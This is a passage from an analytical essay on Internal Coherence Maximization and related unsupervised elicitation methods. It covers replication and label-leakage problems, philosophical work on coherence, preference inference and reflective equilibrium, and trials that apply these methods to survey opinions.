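Wen and colleagues credit most of their success to mutual predictability. When they removed the contradiction rules, results on TruthfulQA got only a little worse, but on Alpaca the search nearly always gave every item the same label. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, left out the explicit search for mutual predictability and tried to get the same gains with simpler methods.

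Each method was measured by how much it closed the gap between a model with no examples and one with many gold examples. If the first scores 50% and the second 70%, a method that scores 65% has closed three quarters of the gap.

Prompts containing a couple of examples with random labels closed between 53% and 93% of the gap, depending on the task. Random labels carry no information about which claims are true, but the examples still show the model the type of question and its format. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought accuracy to within one percentage point of the accuracy with gold labels.

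The next component was bootstrapping, in which a model's predictions in one round become the examples for the next. Two rounds of this, with contradictions removed after each, closed 83% to 100% of the gap. Using further training instead of prompting closed 91% to 99%.

The elaborate search therefore seems mostly unnecessary on these tasks. Mutual predictability may still matter, because bootstrapping probably increases it too. As Shrivastava and colleagues note, each new label is the one that the previous labels make most likely. In the comments on Wen and colleagues' announcement of ICM, a researcher who mentored follow-up experiments wrote that the results had made him more sceptical that mutual predictability is important. Another, who was replicating the work, thought that the contradiction rules and the concept named in the prompt, such as "truthfulness" or "helpfulness", mattered more.

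Wen and colleagues' prompts ended with a space by mistake, which may have lowered some of their scores. Llama normally treats the space before a word as part of the word, so when text ends in a space, it tends to predict a number next. Given "The capital of France is" with a space at the end, the model continued with a distance in kilometres instead of "Paris". When Shrivastava and colleagues removed the space, accuracy rose slightly for prompts with no examples and by more for prompts with randomly labelled examples. On the gender task, they measured about 75% with no examples, compared with Wen and colleagues' 65% or so, and about 78% with gold-labelled examples. This reduces the gap between no examples and gold-labelled ones from 15 points to three. Shrivastava and colleagues aren't sure why their figures differ from the original ones, but think the prompt format may be part of the reason.

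The advantage of gold labels also grows with the size of the training set. With about 2,000 training items, the simple methods nearly matched gold labels. With about 30,000, accuracy with gold labels rose by roughly ten more points, while most of the simple methods didn't improve and some fell to barely better than chance. Shrivastava and colleagues think that a small training set mainly brings out knowledge a model already has, while a large one adds new knowledge. They did not test ICM on the larger set.

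### A rule that gives away the answers

The TruthfulQA result has a more basic problem because Wen and colleagues took its contradiction rule from the gold labels. Answers to the same question had to get the same label if their gold labels matched, and opposite labels if they didn't. For maths, the rule needs only the solutions, since anyone can see whether two final answers differ.

Shrivastava and colleagues illustrate the effect with a question about the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host a national government. The candidate answers, London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, all have the same gold label, so the rule allows only two labelings: all true or all false. A model that knows nothing about Saint Petersburg but knows that Rome is Italy's capital will label all four correctly. The 90.9% on TruthfulQA therefore partly reflects information about the gold labels that the rule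 supplied. The maths and Alpaca results don't have this problem.

The same thing could easily happen with opinions. If a researcher derived the rules from a survey, for example by ruling out pairs of answers that few respondents gave, the labels would agree with the survey partly because the researcher had used it to choose them.

### Trouble running it again

Shrivastava and colleagues tried to repeat the Alpaca and gender experiments with Wen and colleagues' own code and settings. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, worse than guessing, before the search had finished a batch of 256 items. On gender, it reached about 65% and fell back to 60%. Stopping at the peak would have avoided these drops, but finding the peak requires gold labels, which the method is supposed to do without. Other researchers told them of similar problems.

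However, one of Wen's co-authors had independently reproduced the original findings with separate code and a different model, and Mahbub and colleagues later got the search to run on survey questions. The method evidently works for some researchers. But a user with no gold labels can't be sure whether a run worked or collapsed, so the failures matter more than they would with an ordinary algorithm.

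ICM is also slow. Checking one new label means recalculating the probability of every label already in the set, so labelling *n* items takes at least *n*²/2 runs of the model. That is about 33,000 runs for 256 items and 3.3 million for 2,560. Shrivastava and colleagues needed hours on four powerful processors to label 256 items, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes. Wen and colleagues give a faster version for large jobs, which divides the items into groups, trains a model on all but one group, and uses that model to relabel the remaining group.

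### What the user has to choose

Anyone who runs the search on opinions must choose α, the random starting point, the model, the list of items, the prompt wording and the contradiction rules.

The first two are mostly technical. Changing α alters how heavily a broken rule counts, so it affects the content of the labels only as far as the rules do. The starting point should ideally make no difference. Mahbub and colleagues ran the search from several random seeds, which are numbers that fix the program's random choices, and kept the set with the highest score. The other sets are worth examining too, because if one run has Ruth favouring private housing and another, with nearly the same score, has her opposing it, coherence doesn't determine what she thinks.

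The choice of model matters much more, because the model supplies all the links between answers. Two base models trained on different text may differ on which opinions go together, and the search provides no way to choose between them. Running the search with both models would at least show which labels depend on that choice.

ICM works only with questions that have a few possible answers, since it must compare the probabilities of all of them. Mahbub and colleagues kept survey questions with two or three options and dropped those with five-point scales because they saw no clean way to group the answers. This is sensible, but it removes the questions that distinguish mild opinions from strong ones.

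The items also influence which pattern the search finds. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) used statements from a fact-checking site, each labelled for accuracy and, independently, for political leaning. When the prompt asked whether the statements were accurate, nearly every method produced labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy. In a second test, the researchers mixed maths solutions with political claims about what ought to happen, which have no correct label. The methods were about as confident about the politics as about the maths. The researchers did not run ICM, but they did run bootstrapping, a related method that needs less compute. If Ruth's list consists mostly of issues that divide the parties, a search is likely to find labels that follow party lines, and its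 confidence won't show that it has found the wrong pattern.

The wording of the prompt is meant to determine whose opinion the labels describe, so "Ruth would say", "most Republicans would say" and "it is right that" may all give different results. But the wording doesn't always control the outcome. In the accuracy test, the prompt named the right concept and the labels matched a different one.

The contradiction rules seem like the most neutral choice because they appear to involve only logic, as they do for sums. But the published version of ICM checks labels only two at a time. Ruth's budget answers combine higher spending, lower revenue and a smaller deficit. Any two of these are compatible, but all three together are impossible. ICM would therefore miss the one real contradiction in her interview unless the user wrote a rule covering all three.

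Other rules would go beyond logic. A user might require Ruth's answers on welfare and on assistance to the poor to match, because both questions are about helping people with little money. The program would then treat the difference between her answers as an error and change one of them, which could delete a real objection to the existing programmes before the search had compared it with anything else.

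## Deciding whether coherence is evidence about values

A search like ICM produces labels that fit together. On a maths test, this coherence is some reason to believe the labels, because the correct answers fit together too. Whether it is also a reason to believe that the labels describe Ruth's values depends on why coherence is ever a sign of truth. Philosophers have studied this question mainly by thinking about witnesses in court.

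### Why agreeing witnesses are convincing

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, the philosopher C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that when several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, their agreement can make it very probable, even if each report alone is weak evidence. Lying or mistaken witnesses could say any of a huge number of things, so they would be very unlikely to tell the same story by chance.

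Suppose a crime has ten equally likely suspects, including John. Each witness names the real culprit 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine suspects at random. If one witness names John, the probability that he did it rises from 10% to 40%. If a second witness independently names him, it rises to 80%, because two witnesses would both name John 16% of the time if he were guilty but only 0.4% of the time if he were innocent. Small changes to these assumptions weaken or remove this effect.

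| Probability that John is guilty if he is named by | One witness | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent witnesses whose mistakes scatter | 40% | 80% | 96% |
| One witness, whom the others copy | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Independent witnesses who, when mistaken, pick an innocent John half the time | 13% | 16% | 21% |
| Witnesses who guess at random | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Partial copying also makes the witnesses' agreement much weaker evidence. If the second witness copies the first half the time, the two reports together make John's guilt only 47% probable.

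Agreement is convincing in the first row because all the witnesses describe one event, so accurate reports must match. Their mistakes also rarely match, and each witness is somewhat reliable and reports what they saw, not what they heard from the others.

The philosopher Laurence BonJour thought Lewis had asked for too much, because enough agreement between independent witnesses could establish a story even if no report had any credibility of its own. Michael Huemer and Erik Olsson showed that this is impossible on the usual definitions of credibility and independence. If each report alone leaves the story's probability unchanged, and the reports are independent once the facts are given, then all of them together leave it unchanged, as in the bottom row. On these definitions, agreement can only strengthen evidence that the individual reports already provide. Huemer has since rejected the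 definitions and proposed others that leave room for BonJour's claim but don't prove it.

### More coherent is not always more probable

Even with good witnesses, the more coherent of two stories may be less probable. Bovens and Hartmann prove this in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings* (2006), using two sets of three claims. Before any witness reports, each set has the same 5% chance of being entirely true, but the sets differ in how many of their claims are likely to be false otherwise.

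| Number of false claims | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 5% | 30% | 10% | 55% |
| Second set | 5% | 20% | 70% | 5% |

Now suppose independent sources report all the claims in both sets. If each source is ten times as likely to report a claim when it is true as when it is false, the first set has a 61% chance of being entirely true and the second has a 65% chance. If each source is only twice as likely to report a true claim, the chances are 17% and 15%, so the first set is now more likely to be entirely true. Good sources rarely make two mistakes together, so the main risk is a single false claim, which is more likely in the first set. With poor sources, the second set's high chance of two false claims matters more.

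A measure of coherence that depends only on how probable the claims are, separately and in combination, must rank the two sets the same way in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. Bovens and Hartmann's proof applies to every measure of this kind. ICM's mutual predictability is roughly such a measure, although the proof assumes that the probabilities are consistent with each other, and a language model's aren't always.

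The result rules out a guarantee, but coherence can still be useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes computer simulations by Staffan Angere in which the more coherent set was usually also the more probable, for nearly all the established measures of coherence. Roche, in *On the truth-conduciveness of coherence*, argues that coherence raises the probability of truth, though the increase may be small. Hartmann and Trpin (2023), in *Why Coherence Matters*, think it is probably the best guide available when there is no more direct evidence. This seems reasonable for factual questions. A detective who has only witness statements should prefer the ones that fit together, and should re-examine them when they don't.

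### Preferences don't meet the same conditions

True statements about the world can't contradict each other, so if a set of statements is contradictory, at least one of them is false. Logic constrains preferences much less. It rules out preferring A to B while also preferring B to A, as well as cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. With five policies there are ten pairs to compare and 1,024 possible sets of answers, of which 120 form a consistent ranking. Reversing every preference in any of those 120 rankings gives another consistent ranking.

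The answers to yes-or-no questions may not constrain each other logically. For example, someone can answer 20 questions about unrelated policies in more than a million ways without contradiction. If the goal is to recover a group's majority view, even a contradiction proves little, because majority positions can conflict even when each member's own positions are consistent.

Philosophers who discuss factual beliefs call this the alternative systems objection. For any coherent set of beliefs, there may be an equally coherent set that is incompatible with it. Most defenders of coherence respond by giving special weight to beliefs that come from observation. A similar response for preferences would give special weight to what Ruth said. This is sensible, but the search treats her unusual answers as the most likely to need correcting.

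Researchers can make the consistency test stricter by adding an assumption about what a person is choosing for. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) did this with language models in *Incoherent Values?*. They point out that fitting a ranking to a fixed list of choices is easy, and that coherent values should also carry over to new cases. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, each version with more of whatever made the original worth choosing, and had models compare every version with 30 other statements. A coherent model should never become less likely to choose a statement as the statement improves. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 met this standard in 41% of the comparisons without extended reasoning and in 59% with it.

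A similar test on Ruth might assume that if she prefers a programme housing 1,000 families to a tax cut, she should also prefer one housing 2,000 families to the tax cut. But she may have liked the first programme because it was small. The test is stricter than logic requires only because the researcher has assumed that housing more families makes the programme better, which is a judgement about values.

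Mistakes about preferences are also more likely than the witnesses' mistakes to lean the same way. A loaded wording pushes many people toward the same answer, just as a police sketch that happened to look like John would push many witnesses toward naming him. In Ariely and colleagues' noise experiments, an arbitrary first offer shifted a whole series of prices but left them in a consistent order.

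ICM most clearly violates the independence condition. An investigator could get excellent agreement by showing each witness all the other statements and asking for the answer that fits them best. ICM works in much the same way, since one model chooses each label after reading the others. The agreement among the finished labels therefore adds no new evidence. Any evidence the labels give about something outside the model came from its training text.

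That text is a good source for arithmetic, because many people have added five and five and most had some reason to get it right. Political text is less independent. Party programmes, speeches and news agency stories are repeated in thousands of places, so many passages may come from only a few sources. Political text can still be useful evidence of what Republicans tend to think, but it is weaker evidence of what Ruth thinks, because it was written by people who have never met her.

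Ruth's own answers, given months apart, are much closer to independent reports. If she has a lasting disposition, those answers all describe it, and their agreement is evidence about it. An interviewer who wants this evidence has to ask her again, because running the search for longer produces no more reports from her.

### Coherence as a short description

Qiu and colleagues agree that the evidence comes from the model's training, and they explain how a search could extract it. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its probability under a prior, which is what the model expects before it sees any correct answers for the task. This measure is closely related to ICM's mutual predictability, but not identical. An ideal code gives more probable outcomes shorter descriptions, much as Morse code uses short signals for common letters. An outcome with a probability of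 one half takes one bit to describe, and one with a probability of one quarter takes two. The most coherent set of answers is therefore the one with the shortest description.

In the invented public of 100 people, 40 oppose both a bigger Social Security and steep taxes on high incomes. Describing that pair of answers takes 1.3 bits. Only ten people share Ruth's combination of opposing a bigger Social Security and favouring steep taxes, which takes 3.3 bits to describe. A search for the shortest description would change one of her answers to shorten the description by two bits. In a different public, where 40 people held her combination and ten held the other, her answers would have the shorter description. The length of the description therefore depends on the people around her, even when her own opinions stay the same.

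Qiu and colleagues study how to extend a few correct answers to new questions while favouring short descriptions. They prove that the best guaranteed minimum accuracy comes from the prior closest to the process that produces the correct answers, and they argue that a pretrained language model is the closest one available. They acknowledge that a good guaranteed minimum doesn't make a method the best in ordinary cases, and that they haven't compared theirs directly with the alternatives.

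The theory also requires the correct set of answers to have a shorter description than an average set drawn from the prior. In the invented public, the average is 1.7 bits, so the condition holds for the 80 people with typical combinations but fails for Ruth and the 19 others like her. The condition can easily hold for a party's majority opinion and fail for many of its members.

One experiment by Qiu and colleagues shows how coherence can expose a falsehood. They had GPT-5 write honest solutions to hard maths problems, along with wrong solutions meant to convince. When a very small model judged each solution on its own, it found the deceptive ones more probable. But the honest solutions fitted better with solutions to related problems, and a score based on this fit separated the two kinds well. Qiu and colleagues suggest that anyone writing a false argument has to leave out the true statements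 that would expose it, which makes the argument look odd beside related work. This explanation doesn't carry over to an unusual preference such as Ruth's view of taxes, because no fact about the world would show it to be false.

Another of their experiments gives less reason to expect that differences will be preserved. Qiu and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 12 scientific questions and four emotional ones, such as a message from someone who had just lost a job. The model then rewrote its answers in light of one another for 2,048 rounds. The scientific answers took on the style of the emotional ones, until an answer about photosynthesis included the phrase "a sacred invitation". Qiu and colleagues chose this setup because it showed the effect most clearly, and two other setups gave less consistent results. Their search method also differed from ICM. If something similar happened with opinions,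 a person with a conservative view on one issue and a liberal view on another might end up with conservative views on both.

Qiu and colleagues also answer the worry that a search might settle on a coherent but false system, such as a conspiracy theory. They reply that pretraining makes most such systems improbable, and that mistaken ideologies usually turn out to conflict with something new. They cite the defence of slavery, which conflicted with the idea of universal human rights. But universal human rights are a moral principle, not an observation, so a defender of slavery could have restored coherence by rejecting them, and many did. For values in particular, Qiu and colleagues suggest using an already aligned model as the prior. This may work, but it requires someone to supply the values before the search begins.

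### When another pattern is easier to find

The shortest description of a set of statements may concern something other than what the user asked about. For example, Canavan and colleagues asked for factual accuracy and mostly got political leaning. Only methods that combined many signals from the model's internal activity avoided this problem.

Canavan and colleagues also tested how much distractions affect accuracy on maths problems. Each problem came with a correct and an incorrect solution. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one solution, chosen at random, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense usually lowered it by less than two. They think the methods find whichever feature stands out most to the model.

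The test that mixed maths with politics measured each method's confidence by how much of the spread in its scores came from the maths. That share would be close to 100% if the method gave every political claim a middling score, and 50% if it were equally confident about both subjects. No method without correct labels for the task reached 60%, even though some were good at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

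Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture was artificial, and some methods simply learned to tell the two kinds of text apart. The researchers also didn't run ICM. Its contradiction rules might have helped with the maths, where two different answers can't both be right, but would have helped little with the political claims, which mostly don't contradict one another. Until someone tests ICM on this mixture, a confident label from it is poor evidence that the question has a right answer.

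### Separating values from mistakes

Suppose an analyst knew exactly how Ruth would answer every question in every wording. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that the analyst still couldn't work out her values without further assumptions. The paper describes a person by a reward function, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns that reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases and errors. An observer sees only the behaviour the two produce together.

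Ruth thinks the country spends too much on welfare and too little on assistance to the poor. Several combinations of values and errors would produce these answers:

| What Ruth values | How her answers come about |
|---|---|
| Helping the poor, but not through the existing programmes | She makes no mistake |
| Helping the poor by any effective means | The word "welfare" misleads her |
| Spending less on the poor | The phrase "assistance to the poor" makes her give the answer that sounds kind |
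| Neither more nor less spending | She goes along with whatever each phrase suggests |

Asking Ruth other questions might help an analyst choose between these explanations, but only if the analyst assumes something about how she answers them. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is some planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Collecting more answers doesn't remove the problem, since the proof of this already assumes that the analyst can predict her perfectly.

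When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They found three trivial explanations of behavior that are about as simple as any can be. In the first, Ruth values nothing and just behaves as she does. In the second, she values doing exactly what she does, and does it perfectly. In the third, she values the opposite of everything she does and fails every time.

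Sensible explanations have a similar problem. If we take any reward function and planner that account for Ruth's behaviour, reverse the reward function, and make the planner reverse it back, the behaviour stays the same. The program is only slightly longer, because the changes amount to two minus signs. So we can't even use simplicity to tell whether Ruth wants what she appears to want or the opposite.

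Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the trivial ones. A full account of Ruth's biases would need a lot of detail, such as why an arbitrary number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Their results also depend on a reasonable choice of programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is very short. But to design such a language, one would already have to know which explanation was sensible.

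People can judge one another's wishes and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. One such assumption is that departures from coherence are errors. It may be a good assumption for Ruth's budget answers and a bad one for her views on Social Security and taxes, but her answers alone can't show whether it holds in either case.

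A language model might supply better assumptions. Its training text includes many people explaining their choices, regretting them and criticising other people's, so its prior contains far more than a bias toward short programs. This is a good reply to the claim that machines can never infer values, and it would explain why a model could suggest sensible readings of Ruth's two answers about the poor.

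But the people who wrote that text disagree about what is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people a well-known puzzle about risky choices. The participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. A model trained on such people's writing has to favour one view or mix them. ICM also uses the model only to measure how predictable an answer is, not to judge whether it is a mistake.

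### When coherence is part of the justification

The arguments so far assume that values exist before the search and that coherence might or might not reveal them. Coherence has a larger role in reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls described in *A Theory of Justice* in 1971. Suppose Ruth believes that the government should never interfere with private business, but also that the law should stop employers from rejecting people because of their religion. When she notices the conflict, she might give up the judgement about employers or add an exception to the principle. She keeps revising until her principles and her judgements about cases support one another. On this view, that mutual support helps justify them.

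The best argument for caring about coherence among values is that there may be no facts about right and wrong apart from good reflection. Witnesses matter in court because a crime happened whether or not anyone described it well. If morality has no comparable facts, a moral judgement has no event to witness, and the lack of independent witnesses is no defect. Once Ruth has thought hard and her views support one another, it may then be meaningless to ask whether they match some deeper set of values. People also often argue about morality by pointing out that a friend's view of one case doesn't fit the friend's view of another.

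Critics object that the process can begin from poor judgements. Richard Brandt argued in 1979 that making a person's convictions consistent does nothing to show that they were credible in the first place. A thoughtful bigot could reach an equilibrium in which every principle and judgement supports the bigotry. The result about worthless witnesses is similar, since agreement among reports with no credibility adds no evidence about the facts.

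Rawls had partly anticipated this by starting from considered judgements, the ones people make calmly and confidently when they have nothing to gain. Norman Daniels went further in 1979 with wide reflective equilibrium, which also requires principles and judgements to fit background theories about people and society, and requires the person to consider arguments for rival views. This would undermine bigotry that rests on false beliefs about other people, but it offers less protection against someone who has the facts right and doesn't care about outsiders.

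The objection damages some uses of the method more than others. A developer who wants an AI system to act rightly has good reason to worry about whether the starting judgements are correct. But a researcher who only wants to know what Ruth would endorse doesn't need her judgements to be correct, and a faithful method would preserve her prejudices if they survived her reflection.

Another objection is that the process may have several end points. Two people who start from different judgements may both reach an equilibrium and still disagree, which is no problem if the aim is to recover each person's values. The objection is harder to answer if Ruth alone could reach different equilibria depending on which conflict she considered first. For example, each way of making her budget answers consistent might lead her to revise different views afterwards.

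Defenders can reply that a wide equilibrium must fit so much else that few end points will remain. They may be right, but nobody has shown this for real people. Claus Beisbart and others have built formal models of reflective equilibrium, but Qiu and colleagues note that these cover only very simple sets of beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann call the idea underdefined and disputed. Defenders could also accept that Ruth's values are partly unsettled. An honest report of her values would then list the views she would hold at every end point and leave the others open.

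### Whether Ruth or the algorithm does the adjusting

Reflective equilibrium justifies a judgement partly because the person who holds it has weighed the alternatives. Ruth can keep both of her answers about the poor if she can explain why they don't conflict. She can also decide that one conflict matters more than another, or reject a principle because she finds one of its consequences unacceptable, even if the principle fits nearly everything she has said.

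ICM can do none of this, since it can only change labels on a fixed list. It may make the same change that Ruth would have made, but only because people who share her other opinions tend to hold the resulting view too. Qiu and colleagues describe coherence optimisation as a model of reflection in both humans and AI. It resembles the part of reflection in which people revise some views to fit others, but it leaves out Ruth's reasons for preferring one revision to another.

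An algorithm could instead look for conflicts and leave Ruth to resolve them. It can compare far more pairs of answers than she could, and she can quickly dismiss false alarms. But the choice and order of the conflicts could still steer her. If the algorithm first showed her that her view on taxes was unusual for a conservative, she might change it to fit in, and that change might shape her later answers. Researchers could measure how often this happens by showing two groups of people the same conflicts in different orders.

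## Judging the trials on opinions and moral judgements

Two trials published in 2026 ran ICM on opinions and moral judgements, and both found that its labels worked about as well as human labels. How much we can learn about values from these results depends on the content of the items and where the gold labels came from.

### Countries, parties and styles of reply

Mahbub and colleagues used four datasets. One was GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey results, from which they kept 180 questions with answers from all 13 countries they studied. Each country served as a persona. Another was OpinionQA, which contains questions that the Pew Research Center asked a panel of Americans. Its personas are Democrats, Republicans and Independents. For both datasets, the gold label is the group's most common answer.

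In Persona-Tailoring, the model chooses which of two replies a certain kind of user would prefer. Mahbub and colleagues used keywords to sort the dataset's descriptions of users into four styles, including "Direct, Concise, Fact-first". OvertonBench asks open-ended political questions, such as whether colleges should keep their diversity programmes. ICM picks ready-made answers that represent a political group, and the assistant model reads them before writing its own. Another language model then scores from 0 to 5 how well that answer represents the group. These scores correlate at 0.88 with people's ratings.

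On the other three datasets, the labelled items go into the prompt as examples, and the assistant model predicts the labels of items it hasn't seen. These are the results with Llama 3.1 70B:

| Dataset | No examples | ICM's labels | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA | 63.9% | 71.7% | 71.2% |
| OpinionQA | 69.5% | 81.9% | 81.0% |
| Persona-Tailoring | 66% to 85%, depending on the style | 78.7% | 79.2% |
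| OvertonBench (out of 5) | 3.8 | 4.29 | 4.44 |

ICM's labels were about as useful as the gold labels, but on GlobalOpinionQA the two agreed only about 81% of the time, averaged over the countries. The final predictions weren't especially accurate either. Even with dozens of correct examples of a country's opinions, the assistant model was wrong about the country's most common answer on nearly three questions in ten.

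The close match with gold labels also depends on the model. Mahbub and colleagues repeated the experiment with five other models. On GlobalOpinionQA, ICM's examples gave most of them only half to two thirds of the improvement that gold labels gave. The smallest OLMo 3 model did worse with ICM's examples than with none on three of the four datasets.

### Whether coherence matters beyond accuracy

Mahbub and colleagues' most interesting claim is that ICM's labels work because they are coherent, and not just because most of them are right. To test this, they changed ICM's labels at random until the set was less coherent but equally accurate, to within half a percentage point. This meant correcting about as many labels as they made wrong. If 81 of 100 labels were right before, 81 are right afterwards, but the 19 mistakes are scattered over different questions.

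ICM's labels beat the altered ones on all four datasets with Llama 3.1 70B, and in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset. So the advantage is probably real, but its size is unclear. In the main text, Mahbub and colleagues put it at about eight points on GlobalOpinionQA, and write that the altered labels did no better there than no examples. But their appendix gives 71.7% for ICM and 67.0% for the altered labels, a gap of less than five points. By those figures, the altered labels did three points better than no examples. In one of the four rounds of testing behind these averages, the two sets of labels scored the same.

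The appendix also has a result for what appear to be random labels, which makes a useful comparison:

| Examples in the prompt | Example labels that are right | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 63.9% |
| Random labels | about 50% | 61.4% |
| Altered labels | about 81% | 67.0% |
| Gold labels | 100% | 70.9% |
| ICM's labels | about 81% | 71.7% |

The appendix gives gold labels a score of 70.9%, while the main text gives 71.2%. Replacing gold labels with random ones makes about half of them wrong and lowers the score by 9.5 points. If every wrong label did the same damage, making 19% of them wrong would lower the score by 3.6 points. The altered labels scored 3.9 points below gold, so the scattered errors did about as much harm as expected. ICM's errors were just as numerous but did no harm, and this still needs explaining.

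Besides coherence, another possible explanation is that the assistant model would have made many of ICM's mistakes anyway. The base model that chose the labels and the assistant model that learned from them are two versions of the same Llama model, so they probably share many misconceptions about Brazil. When a label repeats a mistake the assistant model would already make, the model's other answers should change little. But a random alteration might produce a label indicating that most Brazilians think women should not have equal rights with men. This conflicts with the model's existing knowledge and could make its predictions worse on every other question about women.

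Studies of wrong labels in prompts give this second explanation mixed support. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) proposes that wrong labels contradict patterns a model learned in training, so the model assigns them low probability. This should be less true of ICM's mistakes, because the search picks labels to which the base model assigns high probability.

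But scattered errors often do little harm. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) reports that replacing correct labels with random ones lowered two models' scores by only 1.9 and 5.0 points. In an experiment from *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), a Llama 2 model classified texts as positive or negative with roughly steady accuracy until 60% of the example labels were random. *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026) describes models that still handled new items well when 40% of the labels in the prompt were wrong.

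Wrong labels may do less harm in these tasks than in questions about opinions. One rule connects all the examples in a sentiment task, and a model can find it despite a few wrong labels. Brazilians' opinions don't all follow from a single rule, so a model may not correct a wrong label for one of those opinions. The Llama 2 model also became less confident once 20% of its example labels were random. Lower confidence would matter more on questions where a model is already nearly undecided.

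Two further controls could separate the explanations. Researchers could replace some of Brazil's gold labels with Mexico's answers until the set was 81% accurate. The mistakes would then follow a pattern, but not necessarily one already present in the model's own answers. They could also change gold labels only on questions the assistant model gets wrong when given no examples, whether or not the resulting set is coherent. If the first set did as well as ICM's, coherence would explain ICM's advantage. If only the second did, the advantage would come from making mistakes that do little harm to its own model.

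Mahbub and colleagues also found that coherent examples made the assistant model's own answers more consistent. When they asked it separately about two opposite answers to a survey question, it accepted one and rejected the other more often if its examples had ICM's labels than if they had gold ones. However, the base model was also very consistent on GlobalOpinionQA without any examples, and its accuracy was only 54%.

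### Claims about what a majority thinks

One item in the trial gives the question of whether women should have equal rights with men, followed by the claim "The majority of people from Brazil would answer this question as: 'Should'". This claim is about what Brazilians think, so a survey can settle it. A Brazilian who opposes equal rights could label it True without inconsistency, and so could a foreigner with no view on equal rights.

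The items from OpinionQA and OvertonBench have the same form, with a political group in place of a country. The Persona-Tailoring items don't mention a majority, but whether a reply suits someone who wants short, direct answers is also largely a fact about the reply. So in all four datasets, the search looks for correct answers that exist independently of the labels, much as it did with maths and trivia.

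This makes the good results less surprising, since a base model's training data probably includes many accounts of what Republicans or Brazilians think. Pew publishes its findings, so the training data may also include the results of the survey used in the test. Questions from surveys taken after the model was trained would show how well it does without those results.

The gold labels also don't distinguish a 52% majority from a 95% one. With three options, the most common answer might have only 40% support. The claim that a majority would give that answer is then false, but the benchmark still counts it as the right choice, so a model that read "majority" literally would score lower.

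Predicting group opinion is still useful, for example to a company that wants its assistant to explain accurately how Republicans see an issue.

### Independents, Brazil and the attempted repair

The method improved results on OpinionQA significantly for Democrats and Republicans, but not for Independents. ICM's labels were right about 90% of the time for the two parties and 76% for Independents. One would expect this gap if the search relies on the model knowing which opinions go together. Text about American politics describes in great detail what Democrats and Republicans believe, whereas "Independent" mainly means that someone declines to join either side.

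Scores rose a lot for Turkey and Jordan, did not rise significantly for Nigeria or Russia, and fell for Brazil. Mahbub and colleagues suggest that the method does worst for populations that appear little in the training text. That may explain Nigeria's result, but not why Jordan did so much better than Brazil, which presumably has far more text online.

They tried to fix the weak results with a little human help. After a first search, the program finds the label that the others predict least confidently. Someone supplies the correct answer, the program fixes it in place, and the search runs again. With one such label in each of four rounds of testing, each country needed four. The researchers compared this with two other ways of choosing which label to correct:

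| Question that gets a human label | Britain | Indonesia | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one ICM is least sure of | 76% | 61% | 70% |
| The one the assistant model is least sure of | 72% | 54% | 37% |
| One chosen at random | 61% | 54% | 42% |

Asking about the questions ICM was least certain about worked best in all three countries. This is promising because the approach is sensible and takes little effort, but the evidence for it is thin. Mahbub and colleagues describe these in one place as the three countries where ICM had scored lowest, and in another as the three where the differences were statistically significant. Countries picked for low scores will tend to improve on a second run anyway, because part of a low score is usually bad luck. Picking countries with significant differences would leave out those where the repair made no difference, and the other ten countries showed no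 significant change, including Brazil and Russia, where the original method had failed.

The researchers also used a single random seed for these runs. With at most 180 questions per country, chance alone could move a score of 70% by about seven points in either direction, which is more than the gap between Britain's 76% and 72%.

The size of Nigeria's improvement is unclear. Mahbub and colleagues describe a rise of more than thirty points from roughly 50%, but a rise that large from 50% would have ended above 80%, not at 70%. They may have meant a relative increase of 33%, from about 53% to 70%, which is 17 points.

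Nigeria's results are also suspiciously sensitive to a single label. Accuracy was 37%, 42% or 70%, depending on which question was given the correct answer in each round. One more fact about Nigerian opinion can hardly be that informative. More likely, the search can settle on several very different sets of labels, and correcting one label pushes it towards one of them. If so, we should put little trust in a run without corrected labels for a country like this, however coherent its labels are.

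Coherence fell in all three countries after the repair, while accuracy rose. The fall is unsurprising, since the search had less freedom, but it means the more coherent labels were less accurate. There is some evidence in favour of coherence from Indonesia. Correcting a random label there produced more accurate labels than correcting the least certain one (81% against 75%), but the more accurate labels were less coherent and led to worse predictions on new questions.

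The "human labels" seem to have been the survey's own majority answers, since Mahbub and colleagues call these experiments simulations. The repair would be harder in practice, because a Nigerian may not know what most Nigerians think. Getting four correct labels could mean running a national poll on those four questions.

### Everyday right and wrong

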